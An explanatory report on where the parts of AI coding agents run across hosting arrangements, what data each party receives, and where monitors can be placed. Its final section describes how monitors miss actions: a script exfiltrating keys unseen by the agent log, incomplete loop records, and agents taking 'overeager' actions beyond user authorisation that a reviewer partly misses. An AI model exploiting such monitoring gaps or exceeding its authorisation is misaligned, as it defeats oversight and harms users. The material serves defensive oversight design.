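# Where an AI agent's computation runs and what that means for oversight

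## The parts of an agent and the machines they run on

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A chatbot answers a question with text, while an agent can also output a request to run a shell command, edit a file or fetch a web page. A program carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the user with no further requests. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and repair software.

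Anyone supervising an agent will want to know where it runs, but the question is ambiguous because the agent's program and its model can run on different machines. When a programmer starts Codex from a laptop's command line, the program reads and edits files on that laptop, and OpenAI calls it a local agent. But whenever the program needs the model's next output, it sends a web request to a server, which by default is in a distant data centre (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

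You also can't tell from a product's name where each part of an agent runs. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a new way to run its agent service, under the headline *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Vonk (2026) compared the headline with the documentation and pointed out that every call to the model still leaves the perimeter.

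### Five parts

The question becomes answerable once it is put separately for inference, the agent loop, tool execution, the session log and the credentials.

Inference means running the model on an input to produce the next output. It needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and usually specialised chips, so it mostly happens in a data centre owned by the model developer or a cloud company. The machines running the model have to receive the whole input.

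The agent loop, also called the harness or scaffold, is an ordinary program that could run almost anywhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* documentation, as of December 2026, lists the loop's functions as including calling the model, routing its tool requests, handling approvals and recovering after a failure. Every request for an action passes through the loop before it is carried out, so whoever hosts the loop is unusually well placed to block actions.

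Tool execution means carrying out those requests, normally inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach. An agent's tools can run on different machines. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* (December 2026), shell commands in its hosted service run in a Linux container, while web search and page fetching run on Anthropic's own servers. If a customer moves the sandbox in-house and puts a firewall around it, the firewall therefore does not restrict the agent's web searches, which are controlled by a separate setting on the search tool. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (December 2026), some connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services, similarly start from the customer's environment and others from OpenAI's.

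The session log is the ordered record of messages, model outputs, tool calls and results in one run. It is different from the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. When a long run outgrows that window, the loop replaces earlier material with a summary; Codex does this automatically past a set length. Someone who reads only the latest model input may therefore see only a summary of the part that matters. The full log, if it was kept, can be stored elsewhere.

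Credentials are the keys and passwords that let the agent use other systems. A single run may involve several, such as one to which the model calls are billed, one for access to the code repository, and one for connecting the sandbox to the loop. OpenAI advises customers to keep the application's main key outside the sandbox and give the sandbox a weaker one. The agent's code can read the weaker key but can use it only to make that connection. Whoever issued a key can usually revoke it, so the issuers are some of those who can cut the agent off.

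### Why Anthropic took the parts apart

Claude Managed Agents is a service that runs long agent tasks for customers. Anthropic's first design put the loop, the sandbox and the session log in one container, a sealed package of software with its own files. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post of 8 April 2026, describes the problems this caused. If a container failed, the session was lost. If a container stopped responding, engineers could see only a stream of events from outside, in which a bug in the loop, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked alike. To find out more, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. Because the container often held the customer's data as well, Anthropic concluded that it essentially could not debug the system.

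The single container also limited where the agent could work, because the loop was designed to run in the same container as everything the agent worked on. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's loop themselves.

Anthropic addressed this by separating what it calls the brain (the model and its loop) from the hands (the sandbox and other tools) and the session (the log). The loop now calls the sandbox like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting back a string of text. If the container fails, the loop receives an error, passes it to the model as the result of the call, and can start a new container from a standard recipe. The loop can now be replaced too, because it writes each event to the log, which is stored outside it. After a crash, a new copy of the loop can read the log and continue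 from the last event. The separation also keeps access keys away from code the model has written, and it shortened the wait for a first response.

OpenAI has made much the same division in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers building their own agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reported in April that a run could now continue after its container was lost. In its documentation, OpenAI still allows the loop to run inside the sandbox and calls this convenient for prototypes, but it recommends keeping the two separate because audit logs and human review can then stay outside any one container.

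Anthropic separated the log, the loop and the sandbox mostly to address engineering problems like crashes, slow starts and stolen keys. The separation also helps oversight, because the record outlives the sandbox and someone can read it without entering the sandbox. Who can read it depends on who hosts the log, and the three parts can now have different hosts.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Codex, running on a company laptop, to fix a failing test. The agent runs the tests, reads the error, finds and reads the source files, edits them and runs the tests again, following the order in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Bolin traces a different request, adding a diagram to a project's documentation, but the mechanism is the same.

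1. The programmer types the request. The agent loop receives it on the same laptop, and nothing has left the machine.
2. The loop, still on the laptop, assembles the first input and sends it to OpenAI. The input holds standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of what the sandbox permits, any project instructions, the path of the current folder and the request itself. In Bolin's example the folder path contains the engineer's user name. The source files have not crossed yet.
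3. OpenAI's servers arrange these items into a prompt and run the model. The output contains some reasoning and a request for a shell command that runs the tests, and both travel back to the laptop. The reasoning arrives as a readable summary together with an encrypted block. The laptop stores the block and sends it back with later requests; OpenAI's servers can decrypt it.
4. The loop checks the command against the programmer's permission rules, asks for approval if the rules require it, and runs the command on the laptop. OpenAI receives nothing while the command runs. If the tests contact a database or download a package, data goes to whoever operates that database or package site.
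5. The loop, on the laptop, adds the command and its printed output to the list and sends the whole list to OpenAI. Test output tends to include error messages, file names and a few lines of code, so this is the point at which the company's code begins to leave.
6. The model requests the source file, then an edit, then another test run. Each request repeats steps 3 to 5, and each adds a call and a result to the log on the laptop. When the tests pass, OpenAI's servers return a closing message and the loop gives control back to the programmer.

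Codex resends the whole history with each request because it does not rely on the server to store earlier requests. Bolin concedes that the traffic grows with the square of the number of requests. If each of *n* requests adds *s* kilobytes, the laptop sends *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes, so fifty requests adding 4 kilobytes each produce a log of 200 kilobytes and about 5 megabytes of traffic. The last request contains nearly the whole run, apart from anything the loop has compressed into a summary, so whoever hosts the inference could read the session from that one message.

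OpenAI cannot see everything the laptop does. If the test command starts a script that deletes a folder or uploads a file and prints nothing about it, OpenAI receives only the command and the printed output. Only someone with access to the laptop or its network can see the deletion or the upload. The same limit applies to the claim in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) that a whole run of Managed Agents "can be reconstructed from its session at any point." The session records every model call, tool call and result, but a result contains only the output the tool returned.

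### The arrangements and their names

In client-side execution, the loop and the tools run on the machines of the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work), while inference usually stays remote. Examples include the laptop in the trace and Claude Code in a terminal, which saves its session log as a plain text file in the user's home folder. In provider-hosted execution, the inference, loop and tools all run on the model developer's infrastructure. The standard form of Claude Managed Agents works this way, and Anthropic's service also keeps the log.

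A split arrangement runs the parts of one agent on different hosts. The term is most useful when the loop and the tools are on separate hosts, as in Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* (December 2026). Anthropic runs the loop and places each session in a queue. A worker program on the customer's machine claims the session, runs each tool call locally and posts the result back to Anthropic. The instructions include a check of where the tools ran, which any deployer could use. The customer tells the agent to write a description of the operating system it finds to a file, then looks for the file on the worker's machine. If the file is there and describes that machine, the tools ran there.

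In third-party-hosted execution, a company other than the model developer or the deployer runs one or more of the agent's parts. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* named Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as companies that could supply the sandbox while Anthropic still ran the loop. E2B, another sandbox company, offers the same division. Its *Claude Managed Agents* (December 2026) describes a sandbox that holds the files, the network access and the runtime logs.

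Inference can also go to a third party, which may not be the company that bills the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude in two forms. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS processes the data inside its own boundary. With the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside that boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*.

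A fully local agent has the model's weights, the loop and the tools on the deployer's machines. Codex can serve as the loop in such an agent, because its user can change the address it sends model requests to. The deployer also needs a model with downloadable weights and a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

The table shows the main host of each part, as the companies described their products in December 2026. The credentials may be stored in yet another place.

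| Arrangement and example | Inference | Agent loop | Tool execution | Session log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side: Claude Code in a terminal | Anthropic | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Client-side: Claude Code in a self-hosted environment | Anthropic | Deployer | Deployer | Anthropic |
| Client-side: self-hosted Managed Agents | Provider the deployer picks | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
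| Provider-hosted: standard Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Split: Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Anthropic | Deployer | Anthropic |
| Third-party-hosted: Managed Agents with an E2B sandbox | Anthropic | Anthropic | E2B | Anthropic |
| Fully local: Codex with a model on the deployer's server | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

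The labels overlap. An agent whose loop runs at Anthropic and whose sandbox runs at E2B is both split and third-party-hosted. For a real deployment, the row listing each part's host is more useful than the label.

"Self-hosted" is the term most likely to mislead, because Anthropic uses it for three different arrangements. In the self-hosted sandbox, only the tools move to the customer's machines. In the self-hosted version of Claude Code, the whole Claude Code program runs on the customer's machines, but a transcript of the session stays in storage so that a user can resume it from any device (Anthropic, *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*). Self-hosted Managed Agents, in private beta since 12 November 2026, also moves the log and the credentials to the customer. Claude itself still runs outside the customer's network, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents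 keeps agent credentials in your environment*. These descriptions rest on Anthropic's account. Vonk had not run the beta and could not measure what the server sends.

The user's screen doesn't reliably show where an agent runs either. OpenAI's glossary for Codex (December 2026) distinguishes a local thread, which runs on the user's machine, from a cloud thread, which runs in a container that OpenAI manages, and the same desktop app can start either. A phone can also direct Codex on a "connected host", a computer elsewhere that supplies the files, tools and shell, in which case the phone runs none of the five parts.

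### Four powers of oversight

It matters which machine hosts each part of an agent because oversight requires several distinct powers, and control of different parts gives different powers. Observing is seeing what the agent does while it does it. Logging is keeping a record that outlasts the run. Interrupting is halting or redirecting the agent before it finishes. A Claude Code user can press the Esc key to cancel the running tool call, and Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a way for customers of the hosted service to interrupt a session remotely. Auditing is establishing afterwards what happened, which requires a record, access to it and some reason to believe that it is complete.

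A party can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, a company might run Codex on its programmers' laptops under a zero data retention agreement, in which OpenAI promises not to keep prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. OpenAI can observe the prompts because its servers handle every one. But it does not log them. Bolin writes that OpenAI keeps such a customer's decryption key but not the customer's data. A month later, OpenAI could not audit the run from its own records, but the company could if the laptops still had theirs. OpenAI can interrupt the run only partly. It can stall the loop by refusing the next model request, but a command already running on a laptop will continue until it finishes or someone at the company stops it.

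## Who receives what in each hosting arrangement

Once a company knows who hosts each part of its agent, it can work out what data each party receives. Nobody can watch, log or audit data that never reaches them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, gave an early statement of the problem. By visibility they mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they assess three measures for getting more of it:

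- An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs, such as a header on a web request, that shows the recipient that an agent is involved and perhaps which one.
- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can step in.
- Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

Most of the paper deals with centralised deployment, in which one company runs an AI system and serves it to users. Chan and colleagues call that company the deployer, but this section calls it the service operator because here the deployer is the customer. The operator can take all three measures because the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through the operator's machines. A flight-booking site receives only the requests the agent sends to it. In decentralised deployment, users download a model and run the agent on their own or rented hardware,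 with no operator in between. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could then ask their largest customers for proof of oversight measures, and that outside services could turn away agents without identifiers.

Many agents on sale in 2026 fall between these two cases because one company runs the model and another holds the files. For these agents, a table of what each company receives is helpful.

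### How to draw up the table

The table has a column for each party whose machines handle any of the agent's data, usually the model developer, the cloud host, the sandbox company, the deployer and the end user. The rows are the kinds of data: prompts, the model's reasoning, tool inputs (the commands and requests the model writes), tool results, files the model never reads, network traffic and credentials.

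A reader can fill in a cell by tracing the data's route and checking whether it passes through that party's machines. A party that handles data could read it at the time, and a party that keeps it can also read it later, so the two need different entries. It also helps to record the evidence for each entry, because a deployer can test where its tools run but usually has to take a company's word that prompts are deleted after use.

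Suppose an insurer's clerks use an agent to check claims. Anthropic runs the model and the loop through Claude Managed Agents, a second company supplies the sandbox, and the claims are in storage rented from a third, a cloud company. The insurer gives the sandbox a password for the storage. The sandbox downloads 200 claims, and the model opens 12 of them.

| Data | Anthropic (model developer) | Storage company (cloud host) | Sandbox company | Insurer (deployer) | Clerk (end user) |
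|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Keeps | None | May handle | Can fetch | Wrote the request |
| Model reasoning | Handles | None | May handle | What the session log shows | What the insurer's app shows |
| Tool inputs | Keeps | None | Handles | Can fetch | What the app shows |
| Tool results | Keeps | None | Handles | Can fetch | What the app shows |
| The 188 unopened claims | None | Keeps | Handles | Keeps | What staff access allows |
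| Sandbox network traffic | None | Requests for the claims | Handles | What the sandbox company's logs show | None |
| Storage password | None | Checks it | Handles | Keeps | None |

What Anthropic receives depends on where the model and the loop run for the first four rows, and on where the tools run for the last three. This is enough to fill in most of the table quickly, but some cells need care.

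Anthropic doesn't receive the 188 unopened claims unless a command prints them. If the model searches the whole folder and the search prints every matching line, Anthropic could receive pieces of all 200 claims in one tool result. The network row also has an exception because the agent's web searches run on Anthropic's servers.

The sandbox company may also receive conversation content, in addition to commands. Anthropic's *Security model* (December 2026), a page on who is responsible for what, notes that this content passes through the worker that carries out the tool calls. If the worker runs at the sandbox company, that company's machines handle the content.

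Sandbox companies also differ in what they let the deployer see. Cloudflare's dashboard shows logs and opens a shell inside a running sandbox, and customers can have a proxy inspect or change outgoing requests. Daytona's customers can log in to a sandbox during a session. Anthropic described in May 2026 how Vercel's firewall adds passwords to requests as they leave the sandbox. The passwords never enter the sandbox, so the agent's code can't read the storage password, although Vercel still handles it.

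### Codex and Claude Code on default settings

In Codex cloud, OpenAI hosts everything. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (December 2026) describes a run in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install software and can read any secrets the customer configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer allows internet access. This protects the secrets from the agent and from anyone who tricks the agent into revealing them. OpenAI still has to hold them to supply them at the next setup.

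When Codex runs on a laptop, OpenAI receives the conversation, but not secrets or files that Codex hasn't read, unless a command prints them. Commands have no network access by default. Web search is separate and uses an index that OpenAI maintains, so OpenAI receives the query, but the web page's owner doesn't receive a visit.

The laptop version also shows why the deployer and the end user need separate columns. The session log is stored on the programmer's machine. The programmer's employer receives no central copy of events unless it turns on an export through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs to monitoring systems. OpenAI leaves that export off by default. When turned on, it covers approval decisions, a snippet of each tool result and the length of each prompt, but it includes the prompt's text only if the employer opts in. On default settings, OpenAI's servers therefore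 receive far more of a session than the employer's security team does.

Claude Code in a terminal splits the data between Anthropic and the laptop in much the same way. Anthropic can also receive some usage data besides the conversation. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, uses telemetry about how often users approve permission requests. The Claude desktop app sends crash data and usage statistics, but administrators can turn off both. The usage statistics contain no prompts or responses. A company that turns off the crash data has to collect its own logs and send them to Anthropic when it wants help.

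In the standard form of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the conversation history, the state of the sandbox and the agent's outputs. Anthropic says the customer can fetch the full event history and delete sessions, but has to delete uploaded files separately.

### Two ways to get Claude from AWS

A company can change who receives the conversation by getting the same model from another provider, and it doesn't have to move any tools to do so. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS are easy to confuse because a customer can use its AWS account for both.

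With Bedrock, AWS processes the data and, according to AWS (December 2026), does not share it with Anthropic or any third party. The table therefore lists the conversation under the cloud host instead of the model developer. If AWS does not share the data, Anthropic cannot spot misuse in these conversations, and only AWS or the deployer can monitor their content. AWS also offers a content filter called Guardrails.

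With the Claude Platform, AWS handles login and billing and keeps an audit trail in its activity log, CloudTrail. Anthropic processes the content and its metadata in a location it chooses. Customers authorise AWS to transfer the content to Anthropic, which suggests that the content passes through AWS. Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy apply. AWS recommends Bedrock to customers with strict rules about where their data may go.

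A security team that sees Claude activity in CloudTrail therefore can't conclude that the data stayed with AWS. It needs to check which of the two services the agent calls. Even if the agent calls Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, the program around the model may also send the conversation elsewhere.

### Self-hosted sandboxes

With a self-hosted sandbox, where only the tools move to the customer's machines, a session goes as follows in Anthropic's documentation (December 2026).

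1. The customer registers a self-hosted environment with Anthropic and generates an environment key. It puts the key on the machine that will run the worker. The customer's main key for Anthropic's service should stay off that machine, because the agent's commands could read it there.
2. Someone starts a session, and Anthropic places it in the environment's queue. If no worker is connected, the session waits.
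3. The worker polls the queue, claims the session and downloads two things that Anthropic stores: the agent's skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and its memory stores (notes that can outlast a session).
4. Claude, running at Anthropic, requests a tool call. The worker runs it on the customer's machine and posts the result back. Anthropic makes the customer's software responsible for supplying these results, though the ready-made workers do so automatically.
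5. The loop at Anthropic gives the result to the model, which requests the next call. Any changes to the memory stores go back to Anthropic. When the session ends, the worker deletes its local copy, but a worker that crashes leaves the copy behind.

The worker opens every connection itself, so the customer doesn't have to allow incoming connections from Anthropic through the firewall. This improves security, but it doesn't limit what is sent over those connections, and any tool result the worker sends still leaves the customer's network.

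Anthropic's service rejects any file or GitHub repository attached to a self-hosted session, so the customer must put the agent's files on its own machine. Anthropic then receives only the parts of those files that appear in tool results.

A customer that hosts its own sandbox must separately decide how the agent will reach private services. Anthropic offers tunnels that let its servers reach tools inside the customer's network using the Model Context Protocol. If a session uses a tunnel, Anthropic's servers make the call. To keep the call inside its network, the customer can instead have the worker offer the service as a custom tool. Anthropic receives the result either way, because the model needs it.

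In a "self-hosted" arrangement, the developer still receives some of the customer's data. When the agent reads a file, the file's contents go to Anthropic as a tool result. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that inside the customer's perimeter "files and repositories don't leave," which is true of a repository as a whole but may have encouraged the common mistake of thinking the developer sees nothing. Anthropic also keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it, along with the skills and the memory stores, including earlier versions of the memories. For this reason, it doesn't offer zero data retention for self-hosting or cover the arrangement for US health data.

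Other companies use "self-hosted" in the same way. In *Self-Hosted Agents* from Cursor, a coding-tool company, the agent's tools run on the customer's machines, while the loop and the model stay in Cursor's cloud. Cursor also receives screenshots and videos of the agent's work so that users can view them in its dashboard.

### What Anthropic cannot see or verify

Anthropic's *Security model* page divides responsibility for self-hosted sandboxes. Anthropic secures the queue, the sessions and the separation between customers. The customer is responsible for the sandbox's software, network rules and keys, what the tools are allowed to access, and how long session content stays on the customer's machines. The page also lists things Anthropic cannot do for the customer.

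Anthropic does not inspect the worker or the sandbox image, which is the package of software from which the sandbox starts. It can't detect anything an attacker has planted in the image, see what the worker does with session content after delivery, or make the customer delete that content.

Anthropic also cannot know that an environment key has leaked, although it may notice unusual patterns of use. The key lets its holder take work from the queue and submit results to sessions, so a thief could presumably claim a session, receive the commands meant for the customer's machine and send back invented output. A customer that suspects a leak should revoke the key. The revocation takes effect the next time a worker uses the key. Memory stores have some extra protection because they require a separate secret for each session.

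These gaps limit what Anthropic's transcript can prove. It records the result a worker reported, and a faulty or hostile worker could run one command and report another.

Memory stores have a subtler version of the same problem. If a customer attaches a store as read-only, changes can't reach Anthropic's copy, but a shell command can still change the copy in the sandbox. Later tool calls read the altered copy, so the agent may work for a while from notes that differ from Anthropic's. Customers who can't accept this have to turn off the agent's shell and any custom tool that writes files.

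### Claude Code on self-hosted runners

In the self-hosted version of Claude Code, the loop runs on the customer's machines too. A developer starts a session from a browser or phone, and Anthropic puts it in a queue. A program that Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* (December 2026) calls a runner then claims the session, copies the code repository and starts Claude Code. Sessions that a developer starts in a terminal still run on the developer's own machine.

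When the company runs the loop in-house, Claude Code sends Anthropic the calls to the model and a stream of session events, including prompts, responses and tool results, and Anthropic stores the transcript. If the company switches the runner to Amazon Bedrock, the model requests go to AWS but the event stream still goes to Anthropic, so two outside companies receive the conversation instead of one.

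The company also loses some control when it switches to Bedrock, because settings and organisation policies that administrators manage through Anthropic no longer reach sessions on such a runner. An administrator who switched for privacy could lose a safeguard without noticing.

The repository copies, build files and secrets stay on the company's machines. Git traffic normally goes straight from there to the code host, but an optional proxy routes github.com traffic through Anthropic instead. Anthropic can also tell whether the runner is still running, because the runner regularly requests work. If the requests stop, the runner loses its claim on the session after about 60 seconds. Anthropic can't tell why they stopped. If someone shuts the machine down without warning, Anthropic's system records a lost worker, as it would after a crash.

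Organisations with a zero data retention agreement can't use these runners at all, which makes sense given the stored transcript.

### Running the whole service in-house

With Anthropic's newest option, the November 2026 beta of self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, the customer runs the server, its database and the workers. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German trade report based on Anthropic's documentation, adds that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. Anthropic does not have to keep a copy of the session history.

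The model calls, which carry the conversation, still go to Anthropic by default. The customer can instead send them to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or through its own gateway, where it could inspect or record the traffic. The choice of provider determines whether Anthropic receives the conversation because this arrangement, unlike the Claude Code runners, has no second event stream.

Calls to Anthropic, unlike calls to other providers, carry IDs for the session, the agent and the environment. The IDs contain no names or content, but they encode when the customer's server created them, and Vonk found that no setting turns them off. Since each call already contains the conversation, the IDs probably mainly add a way to connect separate sessions of the same agent.

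The deployer can also be unaware of which model answered a request, even though Anthropic knows. If Anthropic's safety classifier declines a request, a different and possibly weaker Claude model may answer it. The deployer gets no alert and can discover the switch only by reading the session back. Deployers can turn this behaviour off, and those who need to know which model took an action probably should.

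Zero data retention is possible in this arrangement because the customer keeps the transcripts. An existing agreement with Anthropic covers the model calls only if it is what Anthropic calls "Legacy ZDR", so a customer should check which agreement it has.

The customer takes on work that Anthropic used to do, such as securing the server and spotting unusual use. To help spot unusual use, the server can export its log of tool calls and results to the customer's monitoring system. Pogorelec notes that a proxy keeps passwords out of the sandbox for Model Context Protocol tools and some other supported services, but that customers need to check anything else the agent connects to. According to KIberblick, the agent's shell has all the rights of the worker that runs it, and groups of users that shouldn't trust one another need separate installations.

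Customers also can't move existing sessions into the new system. A company that switches will have its older transcripts at Anthropic, until it deletes them, and its newer ones in its own database. An auditor reviewing a period that spans the switch would have to ask for both sets.

Anthropic may keep some influence through its terms. In *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, Owen (2026) cites a report from The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. Owen gives few details, but such a deadline would fit the arrangement, since Anthropic cannot access the server remotely to fix it.

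### Open-weight models on the deployer's machines

With a fully local agent, no model company needs to receive any of the data. Some data can still leave through the agent's tools. A web search sends the query to the search provider, and a website's operator can see the agent's visit. If the deployer rents its machines, a cloud company operates the hardware that runs the agent and stores its data.

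A deployer that hosts the agent itself has access to all the records that exist, but it has to create them. For example, in the basic version of OpenHands for company servers, users of this open-source coding agent don't have to log in, and all the agents share one set of files and one shell. The deployer may therefore not be able to tell who started a run, and one employee's agent could read another's files. The paid enterprise version adds logins and a separate container for each run.

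### The arrangements side by side

The next table shows which outside companies receive each kind of data on default settings, based on the companies' product descriptions from November and December 2026. "Conversation" covers the first four rows of the insurer's table. The table applies to a deployer that owns its machines rather than renting them, and it leaves out web searches and the sites or services that a command contacts.

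| Arrangement | Conversation | Files the model never reads | Network traffic from commands | Credentials for tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Codex on a laptop | OpenAI | No one | No one | No one |
| Claude Code on a laptop | Anthropic | No one | No one | No one |
| Standard Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | No one, except skills and memory stores at Anthropic | No one | Anthropic, for those in its vault |
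| Claude Code, self-hosted runner | Anthropic | No one | No one | No one |
| Claude Code, self-hosted runner with Bedrock | AWS and Anthropic | No one | No one | No one |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Anthropic, or another provider the deployer picks | No one | No one | No one |
| Deployer's own agent with Claude on Bedrock | AWS | No one | No one | No one |
| Deployer's own agent with Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, via AWS | No one | No one | No one |
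| Open-weight model run locally | No one | No one | No one | No one |

Self-hosting changes the right-hand columns much more than the conversation column. A deployer worried about an agent leaking an entire customer database gains a lot from moving the tools in-house. Moving them does little to stop a model company from reading the documents the agent works on. To prevent that, the deployer has to change who runs the model and check that the loop doesn't send a second copy elsewhere.

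### How the 2024 expectations have held up

Chan and colleagues expected service operators to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. This still largely holds for Claude and for Codex on its default settings. Even when a customer runs the whole Managed Agents service, an outside company has to process the conversation. That company is not always the model's developer, and with Bedrock a cloud company is best placed to monitor. Chan and colleagues saw a role for cloud companies mainly in noticing large deployments that no operator served. They also warned that a few such companies could learn a lot about everyone's activities, a concern that applies at least as much when those companies process the conversations themselves.

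Monitoring doesn't require keeping logs. In self-hosted Managed Agents, for example, Anthropic's classifier can decline a request as it arrives, while the session history is stored in the customer's database.

With a self-hosted sandbox, Anthropic has every command and every reported result but can't verify that the commands ran as reported. Chan and colleagues' description of an operator who can see an agent's inputs and outputs by default therefore needs more qualification, though they did expect operators and tool providers to hold different, complementary logs. Here the deployer is best placed to combine those logs, because it can fetch Anthropic's event history and inspect its own machines.

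Agent identifiers have made the least progress in these products. The three IDs in self-hosted Managed Agents go to Anthropic with the model calls. Claude Code's self-hosted runners come closer to the original idea, because a company's internal services can check a session's token before granting it access. Chan and colleagues wanted outside services to set this kind of condition, but so far it works only within one organisation. Neither mechanism helps an unrelated website find out whether a visitor is an agent, or whose agent it is.

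## Where to place a monitor

A monitor is a person or program that checks what an agent does and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. It can check only the activity that reaches it, so its position matters as much as its quality. The four main positions are at inference, in the agent loop, on the network or in front of the tools, and on the machine where the tools run.

An operating system's log can show actions that an agent's own log leaves out. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a helper script supplied with its instructions. The script does its stated job but also uploads the user's private keys to an outside server. The agent's log records one successful command, while the operating system's log shows a program opening a key file and then connecting to the server.

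### The four positions

Whoever runs the model can monitor the whole conversation, often including reasoning that the deployer receives only as a summary. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A monitor at inference can block an action by withholding the model's output from the loop. But it misses anything a script does without printing it.

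A monitor in the agent loop can compare each tool request with the user's instructions and refuse it before anything runs. It misses activity that doesn't pass through the loop as a tool request. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect and worked out which ones a monitor could check from each position. They concluded that the loop's own permission system checks five. For example, it can check a command that starts a program, but not what that program later does in the background.

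The loop can also keep a faulty record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by coding agents' loops and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent, mostly because its loop had left out tool calls. A simpler version, mini-SWE-agent, produced none. A deployer who plans to monitor a loop's log should therefore test that loop first.

A monitor on the network can be a gateway or an egress proxy. A gateway sits between the loop and the servers that provide its tools, and can read each request in full. An egress proxy sits between the sandbox and the internet, and checks where traffic is going. Both can block traffic, but only traffic that has to pass through them. Toyoda and colleagues found that a gateway on its own checks only one of the 15 routes, the one for calls to tool servers over the web. It checks three if the deployer also sends local tool calls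 through it, and a ban on other outgoing traffic closes off direct connections.

Monitoring encrypted traffic without decrypting it is much weaker. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a method that identified which agent had produced the traffic. Its F1 score was 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications. The method needs a trained model for each agent and provider, and it can't identify which program or user was responsible.

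A monitor on the machine where the tools run usually works through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and the network. Many Linux monitors use eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the kernel. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for agent security, rates this position the hardest to bypass. A kernel monitor can enforce fixed bans, such as "never open this folder". But the kernel has no information about the user's request, so the monitor can't determine whether a connection or file write was what the user wanted.

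Some monitors on the machine can block an operation, while others can only react to it. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a system that refuses some operations before they happen and ends the program after others. Ending a program that has already sent a file doesn't bring the file back.

| Position | What it can check | What it misses | Can it block first? | Who must run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Prompts, reasoning, tool requests and results | What programs do without printing it | Yes, by withholding output | The model's host |
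| Agent loop | User's instructions, tool requests and results | Programs' later behaviour and actions outside the loop | Yes, before each tool call | The loop's host |
| Network or tool proxy | Destinations, and contents if it can decrypt them | Changes to local files and the reasons for a request | Yes, for traffic forced through it | Whoever controls the network around the sandbox |
| Machine running the tools | Programs, files and connections | The user's request and the model's reasoning | For some operations | Whoever operates the machine |

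A deployer with a fully local agent can use all four positions. With client-side execution, the deployer can use every position except inference. With provider-hosted execution, the deployer depends on the monitors the provider runs and the logs the provider shares.

### Asking the user

The simplest monitor in the loop is the user, who approves or rejects each risky action. But people who see many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It had already added a sandbox on the user's machine where the agent can work without asking, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. It had also built auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. This model caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user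 authorised.

If a team's agents would have produced 1,000 prompts without the sandbox, they would produce about 160 with it. Of 100 overeager actions, the automatic reviewer would stop about 83 and let about 17 through.

The 17% applies only to overeager actions, and nobody has measured how many of the 160 remaining prompts involve one, so 17% of 160, or about 27, isn't a valid estimate of the dangerous actions that get through. Most of the 160 are probably harmless. Most of the approved actions were presumably fine too, so the 93% isn't an error rate.

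The figures also come from different samples. The approval rate comes from approval prompts in general, while the reviewer's score comes from 52 actions that Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. The sandbox changes what users have to judge, because they see prompts only for requests to go outside it. To estimate how much harm gets through, a company would need to know how often its agents attempt something harmful, what share of those attempts the sandbox stops, and what share of the rest the reviewer stops.

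The 83% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. About nine of them got past the reviewer, so a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the 52 were actions that an employee had rejected or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

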